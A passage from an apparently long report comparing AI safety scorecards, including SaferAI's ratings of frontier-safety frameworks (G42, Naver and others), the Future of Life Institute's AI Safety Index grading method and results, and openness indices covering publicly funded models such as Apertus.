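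G42's wording usefully specifies the attackers and what they might steal, but "highly unlikely" is still hard to test. SaferAI therefore has another criterion for measurable security goals, on which only two companies scored above zero.

Naver does much better on how often it tests its models. It aims to evaluate them every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, and it scored 90%. Only Anthropic scored higher, and seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

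That 90% looks generous. Naver writes that quarterly evaluation is "our goal", which is weaker than a commitment, and the schedule applies only to what it calls frontier AI. Naver describes its own Korean language model as "hyperscale" AI, the category below, for which its table lists the evaluation cycle as "non-existent". Read literally, the schedule might not cover any model Naver had at the time. Naver also says elsewhere in the framework that large language models should have periodic reviews, so it may have meant something broader.

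### The results

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
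| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Google DeepMind scored higher than G42 on three of the four dimensions. G42 is ahead overall only because of governance, where it scored 38% to Google DeepMind's 12%. Even Naver scored higher on governance than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A ministry that cares most about how a developer finds and measures risks would still prefer Google DeepMind's framework to G42's, and Meta's to both. (A later section covers how much the ranking depends on the weights.)

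State backing does not predict the scores well. The nine American companies averaged 21% and the three with some evidence of state backing averaged 14%, but G42, one of those three, outscored seven of the American companies. Naver and Cohere have the two lowest scores, and they are also much smaller AI developers than most of the others.

None of the twelve companies commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and none gives a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. It would therefore be unfair to reject G42 or Naver for these omissions and choose a US lab instead. Companies could do much better by copying one another: Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework with the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

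### What G42's framework contains

G42's framework, as summarised on its website, defines thresholds for two dangers, help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. It lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". This leaves out much of what worries people about losing control of an AI system, although G42 is one of only three companies that scored above 10% for explaining why they excluded some risks.

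G42 requires stronger protection for a model that reaches a threshold, using two scales of four levels each. The first covers safeguards against misuse. Level 2 adds real-time monitoring and filters on user prompts, while level 3 adds adversarial testing and a gradual release. The second covers security, from models safe enough to release openly to those needing "maximum security measures".

SaferAI gave G42 50% for its misuse safeguards because it describes them in detail for levels 1 to 3 but not for level 4. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same score because they too are more specific about safeguards for current or near-term models than about those for the most dangerous future ones. A company can't easily describe protections it hasn't invented yet, but this leaves the public with the least information about the most dangerous models.

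G42's rank depends on the governance section, which creates a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee safety rules, compliance and incidents. G42 also promises annual transparency reports. According to Finance Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 unveils AI safety framework*, the company will have regular internal audits and an annual external review.

Those are useful commitments, but company executives, including the chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, lead the board. The Future of Life Institute criticises Google DeepMind because it isn't clear which internal body could stop a release without executives' agreement. The same concern applies more strongly to G42, because the UAE's national security adviser chairs the company. A governance score of 38% does not mean that anyone at G42 could refuse a release the Emirati government wanted.

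### SaferAI's part in writing it

The SaferAI paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework before grading it. G42 also names METR as a collaborator, and it is METR's comparison of frameworks that places G42 among the six signatories that pass the strictest test of the Seoul commitments. Both results that put G42 ahead of most American companies therefore come from organisations that helped it write the policy.

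None of this shows that SaferAI graded G42 too generously. G42 scored close to the median on two dimensions and SaferAI marked it down for specific gaps, so the detailed scores don't look like across-the-board favouritism. G42 more likely benefited from the advice of people with firm views about what a good framework should contain. SaferAI's researchers could then have graded its framework honestly and still found more of what they were looking for than in a policy that Google DeepMind's staff had written on their own.

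The score still reflects what G42 has promised, and customers can hold the company to those promises even if expert advice shaped them. But the score is weaker evidence of G42's own understanding of risk, because some of the understanding in the framework may be SaferAI's.

The main safeguard is that SaferAI publishes its reasons. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations from the framework and an explanation, more than 100,000 words in all. Readers can compare G42's high scores with how SaferAI treated similar wording elsewhere. Anthropic also uses the phrase "highly unlikely" in its goals for preventing misuse, but it scored only 50% there, against G42's 90% for security. SaferAI says this is because Anthropic set no such goal for its next level up. That is a reasonable ground for a lower score, and readers can check both documents to see whether it holds.

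Publishing the reasons doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Readers can see whether a sentence is in the framework, but not whether someone at SaferAI suggested it. They also can't tell whether SaferAI would have chosen different criteria or weights if it had never worked with G42. It would have been better for someone outside SaferAI to score G42 without seeing the original scores, starting with governance, because one researcher initially scored that whole dimension.

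### Naver's two frameworks

Naver's 2024 framework is short and covers two kinds of risk. Loss of control means AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and the testing schedule is meant to watch for it. Misuse means using AI for something like a biochemical weapon. For misuse, Naver asks whether a system has a general or a special purpose and whether it needs safety guardrails. The answers lead to one of four outcomes:

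- A general-purpose system with little need for guardrails can be released, with monitoring afterwards.
- A general-purpose system that does need them must wait until Naver has added safety measures.
- A special-purpose system with little need for guardrails is open only to authorised users.
- A special-purpose system that needs them must not be released.

This is easy to follow, and the last outcome is an unusually plain rule. But Naver doesn't explain how to decide whether the need for guardrails is high or low. It gives no test or level of ability for deciding, so two people at Naver could classify the same model differently. It does specify that a working group chooses which issues to raise and that the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, which probably helps explain why governance was Naver's best dimension.

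SaferAI's score of 10% is for Naver's 2024 policy. On July 7, 2026, Naver published a very different one, *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, which deals mainly with services, such as its shopping agent, and describes the 2024 document as a "beta". Naver says testing a single model is no longer enough because it now combines several models in one product, some its own and some from other companies. The Korean news site Edaily likewise describes a shift from a standard based on performance to one that considers context and impact.

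The new framework sorts risks by who might suffer (users, the wider public or the "AI service ecosystem") and by what is at stake (life and safety, economic value or fair treatment). It has no category for loss of control, no thresholds for dangerous abilities and no three-month schedule, and it drops the rule against releasing the riskiest systems. A service in the highest risk group now needs an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards. Naver says it will use its evaluations to decide whether a service meets its safety standards, but it doesn't say what happens if the service fails.

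Naver's governance is stronger, at least as described. In March 2026 Naver set up an AI Safety Center, which supports the teams that build services and is supposed to stay independent of them. Naver also plans to publish regular progress reports and take advice from outside experts.

Under SaferAI's criteria, the new framework would probably lose most of the 90% for testing frequency and gain some points on governance, so the total score could rise or fall. But for a ministry that wants to put a chatbot on a benefits website, the new framework may be more useful than the old one. It covers the risk that the service could harm its users or treat them unfairly, which is a more likely problem there than a biochemical weapon.

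The change also casts some doubt on Naver's record on the Seoul commitments. Naver promised a framework focused on severe risks, and version 2.0 no longer has that focus. If version 2.0 has fully replaced the older policy, Naver is in a similar position to IBM or Samsung, with an AI safety document that isn't the one it promised. But a copy of the 2024 framework names the AI Safety Center as its manager, so Naver must have reissued it in 2026 and may intend to keep both.

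### How far the scores are out of date

The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026, but nobody seems to have reported new scores from that month. The last traceable changes are small. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. In the later round of twelve, Anthropic and Meta each lost one percentage point, xAI lost two, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed the same. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024, but SaferAI was reading system cards and research papers then, so the drop may only reflect the change of method.

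The frameworks themselves have changed more than that. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. SaferAI's scores may already reflect some of these updates. For example, the institute lists manipulation among the subjects Google DeepMind has added, and the version SaferAI graded already covered it. But Anthropic and Naver have published newer policies than the ones SaferAI scored.

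The new scores are hard to predict, as Anthropic's example shows. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, is built around regular risk reports and has a section on external review, including who the reviewers are and what they may see. Anthropic should score higher on those points. But it has also weakened its promise to pause, for which SaferAI had given it 50%, the joint highest score.

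SaferAI's method gives the most credit for the firmest wording, whether or not the company is likely to act on it, and has no way to reward honesty about constraints. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit, argues that such honesty is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. The argument for SaferAI's approach is that outsiders can hold a company to a firm promise, but can do very little with a statement that it will use its judgement.

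California law may make this tension worse. The state can now fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives American labs a reason to promise less. G42 is not subject to that law, so a bold promise carries less legal risk for it. That difference could explain part of any future lead for G42.

### Text and conduct

SaferAI grades what a company has written, but its scores are easy to mistake for a measure of what the company has done. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), for example, reported that 100% means a company has implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion. The mistake is understandable because SaferAI's own scale describes a perfect score in terms of exemplary "implementation", although its researchers saw only the documents.

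xAI's release of Grok 4 without a system card, despite its promise to share evaluation results, is the clearest example of how far the two can diverge. The company's draft framework had also included specific limits for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those limits on cybersecurity tests. In August 2025 xAI published the final framework, with the limits removed. On paper, xAI was still second of the twelve for describing how its models could cause harm, with 31%, because it sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. It deserved credit for that, but the score would have been a poor guide to what xAI would do at its next release.

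A framework can also contain the right elements and still be bad. SaferAI gives credit for setting a threshold even if the threshold is so high that a model would be dangerous long before reaching it. It also gives credit for promising outside audits even if the firm doing them lacks the necessary skill or independence.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a method that gives graders more freedom to consider such problems. The method has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders decide. Two criteria concern whether the framework would work if the company followed it. Three concern whether the company is likely to follow it, including whether the people in charge have the authority and resources they need. The last two concern transparency and outside scrutiny.

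With this rubric, a grader could give G42 a good mark for its security goals and a poor one for a governance board run by executives. SaferAI's percentages are easier to check because each depends on a short checklist and a quotation, whereas two experts using the rubric could easily disagree about whether a company is likely to keep its word. The paper proposes the rubric but does not grade any company with it. It suggests using expert surveys, structured rounds of expert discussion, or audits, of which only audits would give graders evidence from inside the company.

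An independent compliance review is an audit of this kind. The reviewer turns each promise in the framework into a question with a definite answer. To check Naver's 2024 testing schedule, for example, a reviewer would ask for the date and results of every evaluation since June 2024 and records of how much computing power each model used. Gaps of more than three months between evaluations would need an explanation. Staff interviews could then show whether the results reached the board's risk committee and whether anyone delayed a release because of them.

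Outsiders could see that Grok 4 had no system card, but not why. A reviewer with access to xAI's records could have found out whether the company ran the tests, who saw the results before the release, and who decided not to publish them. It matters a great deal whether xAI never ran the tests or had good results and was slow to write them up.

G42's promise of an annual external review is therefore one of the most valuable parts of its framework, if the company keeps it. The framework dates from February 2025, so the first review should have taken place by early 2026. A ministry could ask G42 who did the review, what the reviewers were allowed to see and whether they found any breaches. The reviewer should have no stake in the policy or in the Emirati state. The first condition rules out SaferAI and METR. The reviewer would also need freedom to report bad news, and all twelve companies scored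 0% on the criterion about not interfering with external evaluators' findings.

The best argument for grading the text of a safety framework is that a company with a vague one could pass a compliance review without having done very much. Reviewers can only test commitments that are specific enough to break, and Google DeepMind could hardly fail a review of measures that it "may" adopt.

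## How an expert panel grades companies in the AI Safety Index

Mistral came last in the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, scoring 0.33 on a scale that runs to 4.3. The three Chinese companies scored between 0.47 and 0.88, and the four leading US labs between 1.32 and 2.66. SaferAI grades only the text of a framework, whereas the Future of Life Institute also gives its reviewers for the index test results, lawsuits, staff complaints and military contracts. A well-written policy therefore counts for less, but it is harder to tell why a company got its grade.

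The July edition seems to be the latest as of early December 2026, but another may come soon, since Cumming announced the previous winter edition on December 2, 2025. The July grades predate Mistral's Large 4, Z.ai's decision to withhold the weights of GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's new policy on systemic risk.

### From evidence to grade

The 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. For each domain, institute staff compile a grading sheet that shows the evidence on all nine companies side by side.

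Seven outside experts then grade the companies, each covering only the domains in their own field. A short scale describes each letter grade. A safety framework gets a B if it covers the main risks with defined thresholds and oversight, and a D if it is vague about risks and safeguards. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can treat bug bounties as important while another ignores them. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domains. Since the domains count equally, the four indicators on existential safety matter as much in total as the ten on information sharing.

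Outsiders can't exactly reproduce a company's overall score from its domain grades, because the institute publishes only letters for the domains and each letter covers a range of averages. Mistral, for example, got an F in five domains and a D- in information sharing. If each F were worth 0 and the D- exactly 0.7, its overall score would be 0.7 ÷ 6, or about 0.12, but the published score is 0.33. The institute doesn't state its rounding rule, but the overall grades are consistent with giving each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Under this rule, an F is any average below 0.7.

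Under that rule, Mistral's six domain averages must add up to about 6 × 0.33, or 1.98. Information sharing contributes between 0.7 and 1.0, which leaves roughly 1.0 to 1.3 for the five domains marked F. So in at least two of those five, at least one reviewer graded Mistral above F. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which reviewers gave the higher grades or how high they were.

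The other eight companies' scores fit the same rule. The only discrepancy is in OpenAI's overall grade. Its score of 2.28 should be a C, as it is in the institute's table, but the institute's text lists it as a C+.

### The results

The earlier scores in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which did not include Mistral.

| Company | July 2026 | December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
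|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
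| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

DeepSeek's score fell by more than half in seven months, which is weak evidence that the company became less careful. For example, its governance grade fell from D to F, although the institute reports no new governance incident. Between the editions, one new reviewer joined the panel, the institute added two indicators on current harms, and most of the companies released new models. The published material doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

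### Which documents were missing

In three domains, most of the evidence consists of documents. The next table compares four companies with the leading US labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta), using the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets and its summary of the governance results. A human uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

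| Evidence sought | Mistral | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Leading US labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | None | None | None | None | All four |
| Outside safety tests before release | No public mention | None, by its own account | No public mention | No public mention | All four |
| Bug bounty | None found | None found | None found | None found | All four |
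| Published safety framework | None | None | None | None | All four |
| Published whistleblower policy | None | None | None | None | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Human uplift trial of the model assessed | None | None | None | None | None |
| Independent review of the company's own safety tests | None | None | None | None | None |

The first four rows separate the US labs from the national developers. The last two show gaps across the whole industry, so they are no reason to prefer a US lab. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F for risk assessment because they lacked dangerous-ability results, outside tests and bug bounties.

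Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of whether AI can find flaws in real software. The institute didn't count this as risk assessment, although Anthropic's cyber tests include the same benchmark. Anthropic used its result to decide how dangerous its model was, while Z.ai presented its score as an achievement. The distinction is sound, but Z.ai's score shows that a company may already have some of the data a risk assessment needs.

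For safety frameworks, the reviewers could consider only texts written by other organizations. The three Chinese companies have signed commitments written by a research institute under China's industry ministry. These include appointing someone responsible for AI safety and assessing misuse in frontier fields. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic". Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- rather than an F because they have dedicated safety teams. The grading sheet lists the Seoul commitments for Mistral but not for Z.ai, although Z.ai signed them too.

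The reviewers disagreed about how to grade missing evidence on governance. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. All three companies got an F. Alibaba got a D-, even though the institute cites a documented case of the company retaliating against an employee who reported a sexual assault. The institute also recommends that Alibaba set up a whistleblowing channel "even absent reported incidents", which contradicts its own evidence.

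A better scale would include a mark for insufficient evidence. In risk assessment, an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", which combines two separate claims. Mistral's lack of disclosure supports the first claim but not the second, because the company may have run tests without publishing the results. The additional mark would help a ministry decide whether to ask Mistral for documents or avoid the company.

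If Mistral published a framework as good as Meta's, its grade in that domain would rise from F to C-. This would add between 0.17 and 0.33 to its total score, bringing it to 0.50 to 0.66, which is still an F overall. On METR's list, the same framework would mean that Mistral had kept a promise it is now listed as having broken.

### Test results

Mistral also did badly in the current harms domain, where missing paperwork matters much less because outsiders can run benchmarks without the company's help. Z.ai got a C- there, and between 30% and 60% of its overall lead over Mistral comes from this domain.

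The institute uses four sets of benchmark results, and Mistral's Large 3 came last on all of them among models from the eight companies with scores. The widest gap was on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that laws or company policies would forbid. Mistral's model scored 40%, while Google's and xAI's, the next lowest, scored 77%. Z.ai's scored highest, at 94%.

HELM Safety, another Stanford benchmark, exaggerates the gap between Google, which averages 0.87, and Mistral, which averages 0.67. One of its five tests, on social bias, counts only answers that exactly match the expected one, so a model can fail it through formatting alone. Google's model scored 0.00 on this test and Mistral's scored 0.14, but Google's published average leaves the test out while Mistral's includes it. If the test counted for both, Google's average would fall to 0.70, and if it counted for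 neither, Mistral's would rise to about 0.80. Google's AIR-Bench average also looks wrong, because it is lower than Google's score in each of the four categories. Mistral would still come last on both benchmarks if these averages were corrected.

The same grading sheet has information about Mistral's government customers that the FMTI's scorers didn't get from the company. It lists contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces and puts defence at 10–15% of Mistral's revenue. It also quotes the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that choices about deployment and usage "are not our business". This evidence probably had little effect on the grade, since the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, but it is useful for judging how close Mistral is to the state.

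### The company survey

On April 20, 2026, the Future of Life Institute emailed the nine companies a survey of 35 questions, mostly about whistleblowing, outside testing, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

The five companies that answered also have the five highest scores. They average 1.83, and the other four average 0.58. Answering can't explain much of that difference, because Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, yet their scores are only 0.01 apart.

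Changes since the previous edition are slightly better evidence of whether answering the survey raises a company's score. As Kulp reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), Meta was then the only American company that hadn't responded. It has since answered, and its score rose by 0.22, but it had also published a new framework and a long safety report on its Muse Spark model, which are an obvious alternative explanation. xAI stopped answering and lost 0.52, partly in governance and information sharing, where a company's answers should help most. But DeepSeek, which answered neither time, also scored lower in both domains, so xAI's losses there may not be an effect of the survey.

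The survey fills some gaps in the public record. Google DeepMind has not published its whistleblower policy but gave the institute details of it. Z.ai disclosed that its Safety Center has at least ten technical staff, who work on problems such as preventing jailbreaks, and that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The disclosure about testing can't have helped Z.ai's grade, but buyers learn more from it than from Mistral's silence. The institute publishes the answers in full but does not verify them.

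### Chinese regulation and filings nobody can read

Reviewers also receive a briefing on Chinese regulation, which sorts the rules into five kinds: national law, local law, voluntary technical standards, drafts, and policy guidance. National law, the most important of these, requires companies to file details of their algorithms with regulators, assess security before launching a service, label AI-generated content, and keep records of where training data came from. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Regulators use the voluntary standards to judge whether a company has met its legal duties, so most companies follow them.

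The institute provides the briefing because it thinks it's unclear whether an American company's voluntary promise or a Chinese draft rule is the better sign of future conduct. Reviewers also get a summary of the EU's code of practice and of laws in California, New York and Illinois, so they see some of the Western companies' legal duties.

The institute also attributes the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely to Chinese regulation, but its own results only weakly support this. Alibaba and DeepSeek are based in Zhejiang province and so face the same national and local rules, yet Alibaba scored 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. In risk assessment, the briefing reports no binding national rule on frontier risks, and all three companies got an F. In safety frameworks, it reports only a voluntary standard and some policy guidance, and the reviewers attributed the two D- grades to safety teams.

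Regulation visibly helps with watermarking, one of the indicators for current harms. The institute credits all three Chinese companies with marking AI-generated text and images on the grounds that a national standard requires it. It found no such marking at Mistral, and none for text at Anthropic. But a legal duty is only indirect evidence of what a company does. Chinese law also forbids AI services to collect unnecessary personal information, yet a Chinese government cybersecurity centre found in 2025 that Z.ai's chatbot app had collected more than users had authorised.

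A transparency index should not count filings to a regulator, because the public can't read them, though a scorecard that measures something else might. China's internet regulator publishes lists of the AI services that have completed registration, but not the security assessments behind them. Outsiders can learn that a company passed, but not what the test was or how narrowly it passed.

The AI Safety Index also tries to measure what companies do in practice, so a filing with a regulator deserves some credit. A regulator that can fine a company or close its service has more power over it than a reader of its system card. Some test results, such as those on biological weapons, may also be safer with a regulator than on a website. The credit should be small unless the filing covers the risk being graded. Chinese security assessments deal largely with content and data, so they can't substitute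 for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The same rule should apply in every country. Mistral may have sent the EU's AI Office a safety framework that the public can't see. If a Chinese filing earns partial credit, that framework should too. A national developer's filing may go to a body that belongs to the government funding the model, which makes it worth less than a report to an independent regulator. The index could show this by grading what a company publishes separately from what it must report to a regulator.

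### Objections to the index

The Future of Life Institute, which runs the index, also campaigns on AI safety. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with similar concerns. Kulp reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, wants companies to be required to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. The institute's defence is that outsiders assign the grades and that it publishes the evidence they used. That helps, but the institute still chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence.

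Existential safety is the domain closest to the institute's cause, and it makes up a sixth of every company's overall score. Without it, the leading companies would all score higher, but the order of the nine would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba might swap places. This holds for any domain averages consistent with the published letter grades. A reader who thinks the institute exaggerates the danger of superintelligence can therefore distrust the scores themselves and still find the ranking useful.

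One information-sharing indicator is much harder to defend. It records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute itself recruited signatories for the statement, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. A company could publish everything it knows about its models and still disagree with the ban. Another of the ten indicators in that domain is whether the company answered the institute's survey. With equal weights, each would account for less than 2% of the total, so neither could change Mistral's or OpenAI's score much. The endorsement indicator should still be dropped because it rewards agreement with the institute, whereas the survey indicator at least rewards disclosure.

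Letting reviewers set the weights has an advantage over SaferAI's checklist, because an expert can discount a policy that a company ignores. Meta's whistleblower policy looked reasonable on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. The drawback is that nobody can reproduce the grades. The institute doesn't disclose how many reviewers graded each domain or how far they disagreed. If five people graded governance and one raised Alibaba's grade from D to D+, its total score would rise by 0.01, which is the size of the gap between Alibaba and Z.ai.

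Axios reports a reply to the July edition from only one of the nine companies, Mistral. It objected that the index penalises open models, since its customers decide how to deploy them and can add whatever safety controls they need. One indicator does favour closed models, because it assesses whether a company stops users from removing safeguards, which is very difficult once the weights are public. But the privacy indicator favours open models, because customers can run them on their own machines. Z.ai also released the weights of its flagship model and still got a C- for current harms.

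Mistral's argument is stronger on the benchmarks. A company that expects business customers to add their own filters may deliberately make its model refuse fewer requests, and AIR-Bench tests the model without those filters. But the argument doesn't explain the F for risk assessment, because Mistral could test a model for dangerous abilities and publish the results before releasing the weights. A ministry that downloads the model and must supply its own controls needs those results more than a customer of a closed service does.

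## Scoring publicly funded models that the main indices omit

Openness ratings measure how much of a model the developer releases for others to use, inspect and rebuild. They cover many public and academic projects that the FMTI and the AI Safety Index leave out. For example, the FMTI excludes Apertus because universities made it, but Apertus is second of 123 models on the European Open Source AI Index, an openness rating that Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) introduced. IBM came first on the 2025 FMTI with 95 points, while its Granite model is 71st on the European index. Openness ratings have no item on whether anyone tested the model for severe risks.

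### What the openness ratings count

The European Open Source AI Index, hosted at Radboud University in the Netherlands, defines 14 items in three groups. The five availability items are the data and weights for both the base model and the version people talk to, and the training code. The six documentation items are descriptions of the code and the hardware architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet describing the training data. The three access items are a packaged release, a programming interface and an open licence. *How Open Are Open Models?* describes the Radboud method behind the index, which gives each item 1 point if it is open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed.

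The European Open Source AI Index has a lenient rule on data. A developer can satisfy it by disclosing any one of four things: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A developer that only lists its sources could therefore get the same mark as one that releases everything.

When Apertus came out in September 2025, the European Open Source AI Index credited it with releasing well-documented data, weights and code. It lacked a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper and a package for Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. The preprint appeared that month, and Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues have since published a peer-reviewed version, *Apertus*.

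The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched an Openness Index last December. It awards up to six points each for a model's weights, its training data, and its method and code, then converts the total out of 18 to a scale of 100. According to the index's specification, about half of the 18 points depend at least partly on licence terms, which matter much more to a company that wants to build on the model than to someone who wants to know how it was made.

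Apertus gets all six points for its weights and all six for its method and code. It gets only four for data because the licence requires users to credit the source, so its total is 16 out of 18, or 89 out of 100. OpenAI's o3 gets one point, or 6 out of 100, probably for having a programming interface, though one that hides the model's reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets two points for an interface that shows everything the model writes, but none for its post-training data, method or code.

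The Model Openness Framework, published through the Linux Foundation in 2024, sorts models into three classes instead of ranking them. The lowest class requires the final weights, a description of the architecture and basic documentation, all under open licences. The next class adds training and testing code, and the highest adds the training data and intermediate versions of the model. Apertus has released most of what the highest class requires. But developers can classify their own models, so a class is weaker evidence than a score from outsiders.

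### Publicly funded models beside the US labs

The next table shows where selected models stood on the European index on August 27, 2026, beside their developers' FMTI scores. The FMTI often scored a different model from the same company.

| Model | Developer | State involvement | Place on the European index (of 123) | Developer's FMTI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | Public research consortium | 2 | None |
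| K2-V2 | LLM360, Abu Dhabi | Project of a state-founded university | 13 | None |
| EuroLLM 22B | UTTER, a European research project | EU funding | 14 | None |
| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Public research centre | 35 | None |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | None | 61 | 35 |
| Granite 4.0 | IBM | None | 71 | 95 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | None | 83 | 41 |
| Falcon H1 | TII | Government research body | 84 | None |
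| Llama 4 | Meta | None | 86 | 31 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | Minority public stake | 96 | 18 |
| EXAONE | LG | Chosen for a state programme | 100 | None |
| Jais | G42 | State-linked company | 109 | None |
| Grok 2 | xAI | None | 122 | 14 |

A gap of a few places means little. Models with equal scores seem to appear in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that Falcon and Gemma are tied.

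IBM's position is not due to the newer model, because in July 2025 the European index ranked Granite 3.3, the version the FMTI scored, 56th of 99. The two scorecards measure different things. IBM earned at least 31 of the FMTI's 36 points on use, which cover subjects such as customers, monitoring and rules for users. The European index has almost nothing on these, so a company that explains its business very well can still rank below a university that releases much more.

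State backing does not predict the order either. K2-V2, Falcon and Jais all come from Abu Dhabi and have some connection to its government, yet they rank 13th, 84th and 109th. The high-ranking public projects are all run by researchers who have their own reasons to publish data and code. TII is also a research body, but it releases its models much as Google and Meta do.

The other index gives a similar result. Fourteen models shared the top score of 89 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in early December 2026. Eight are from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, four are from the Abu Dhabi university project behind K2-V2, and two are versions of Apertus. Nvidia was the highest-scoring company, with 83, so a large company can come close to the top even though the leading US labs do badly on openness.

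Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports the view that full releases are rare. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none included the "data recipe" that, in its reading, the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The report's introduction credits the Swiss consortium with releasing weights, data and training code, so Apertus was presumably not among the sixteen. Mozilla's choice of standard is a little confusing, because the report prints the initiative's ten-point definition for software, which doesn't mention training data. The requirement for information about data comes from a separate 2024 definition for AI.

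An open developer can still document its training data poorly. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the summaries of training data that the EU's AI Act requires. It gave the summary for the first Apertus 92.90% for transparency, which AIAL reports was the highest score at the time. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary for the next version 54.24%, a C. In the new summary, the team says it used web crawlers but gives no details about them, so that section scored 2.35%. AIAL found that the other sections largely met the earlier standard. The unweighted average of the eight sections would have been 83%, so the low grade also depends on how heavily the crawler section is weighted.

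### Ten FMTI indicators applied to Apertus

The openness ratings don't show how Apertus would compare with a US lab by the FMTI's criteria. The table below illustrates such a comparison by applying ten of the FMTI's 100 indicators to *Apertus*, the technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), but it does not give an FMTI score. It shows each rule in shortened form, and the last column gives Anthropic's published result for Claude 4.

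| Indicator | Rule in brief | What the Apertus report contains | Apertus | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data size | State how much data the model trained on | 15 trillion tokens, all text | 1 | 0 |
| Languages | Break the data down by language | 1,811 languages, about 40% of the data not in English, and an appendix on their distribution | 1 | 0 |
| Replicability | Give enough detail for outsiders to reassemble the data | Openly available sources, with scripts for rebuilding the dataset | 1 | 0 |
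| Computing power | State the total for the training run | 6.74 × 10^24 operations for the 70B model | 1 | 0 |
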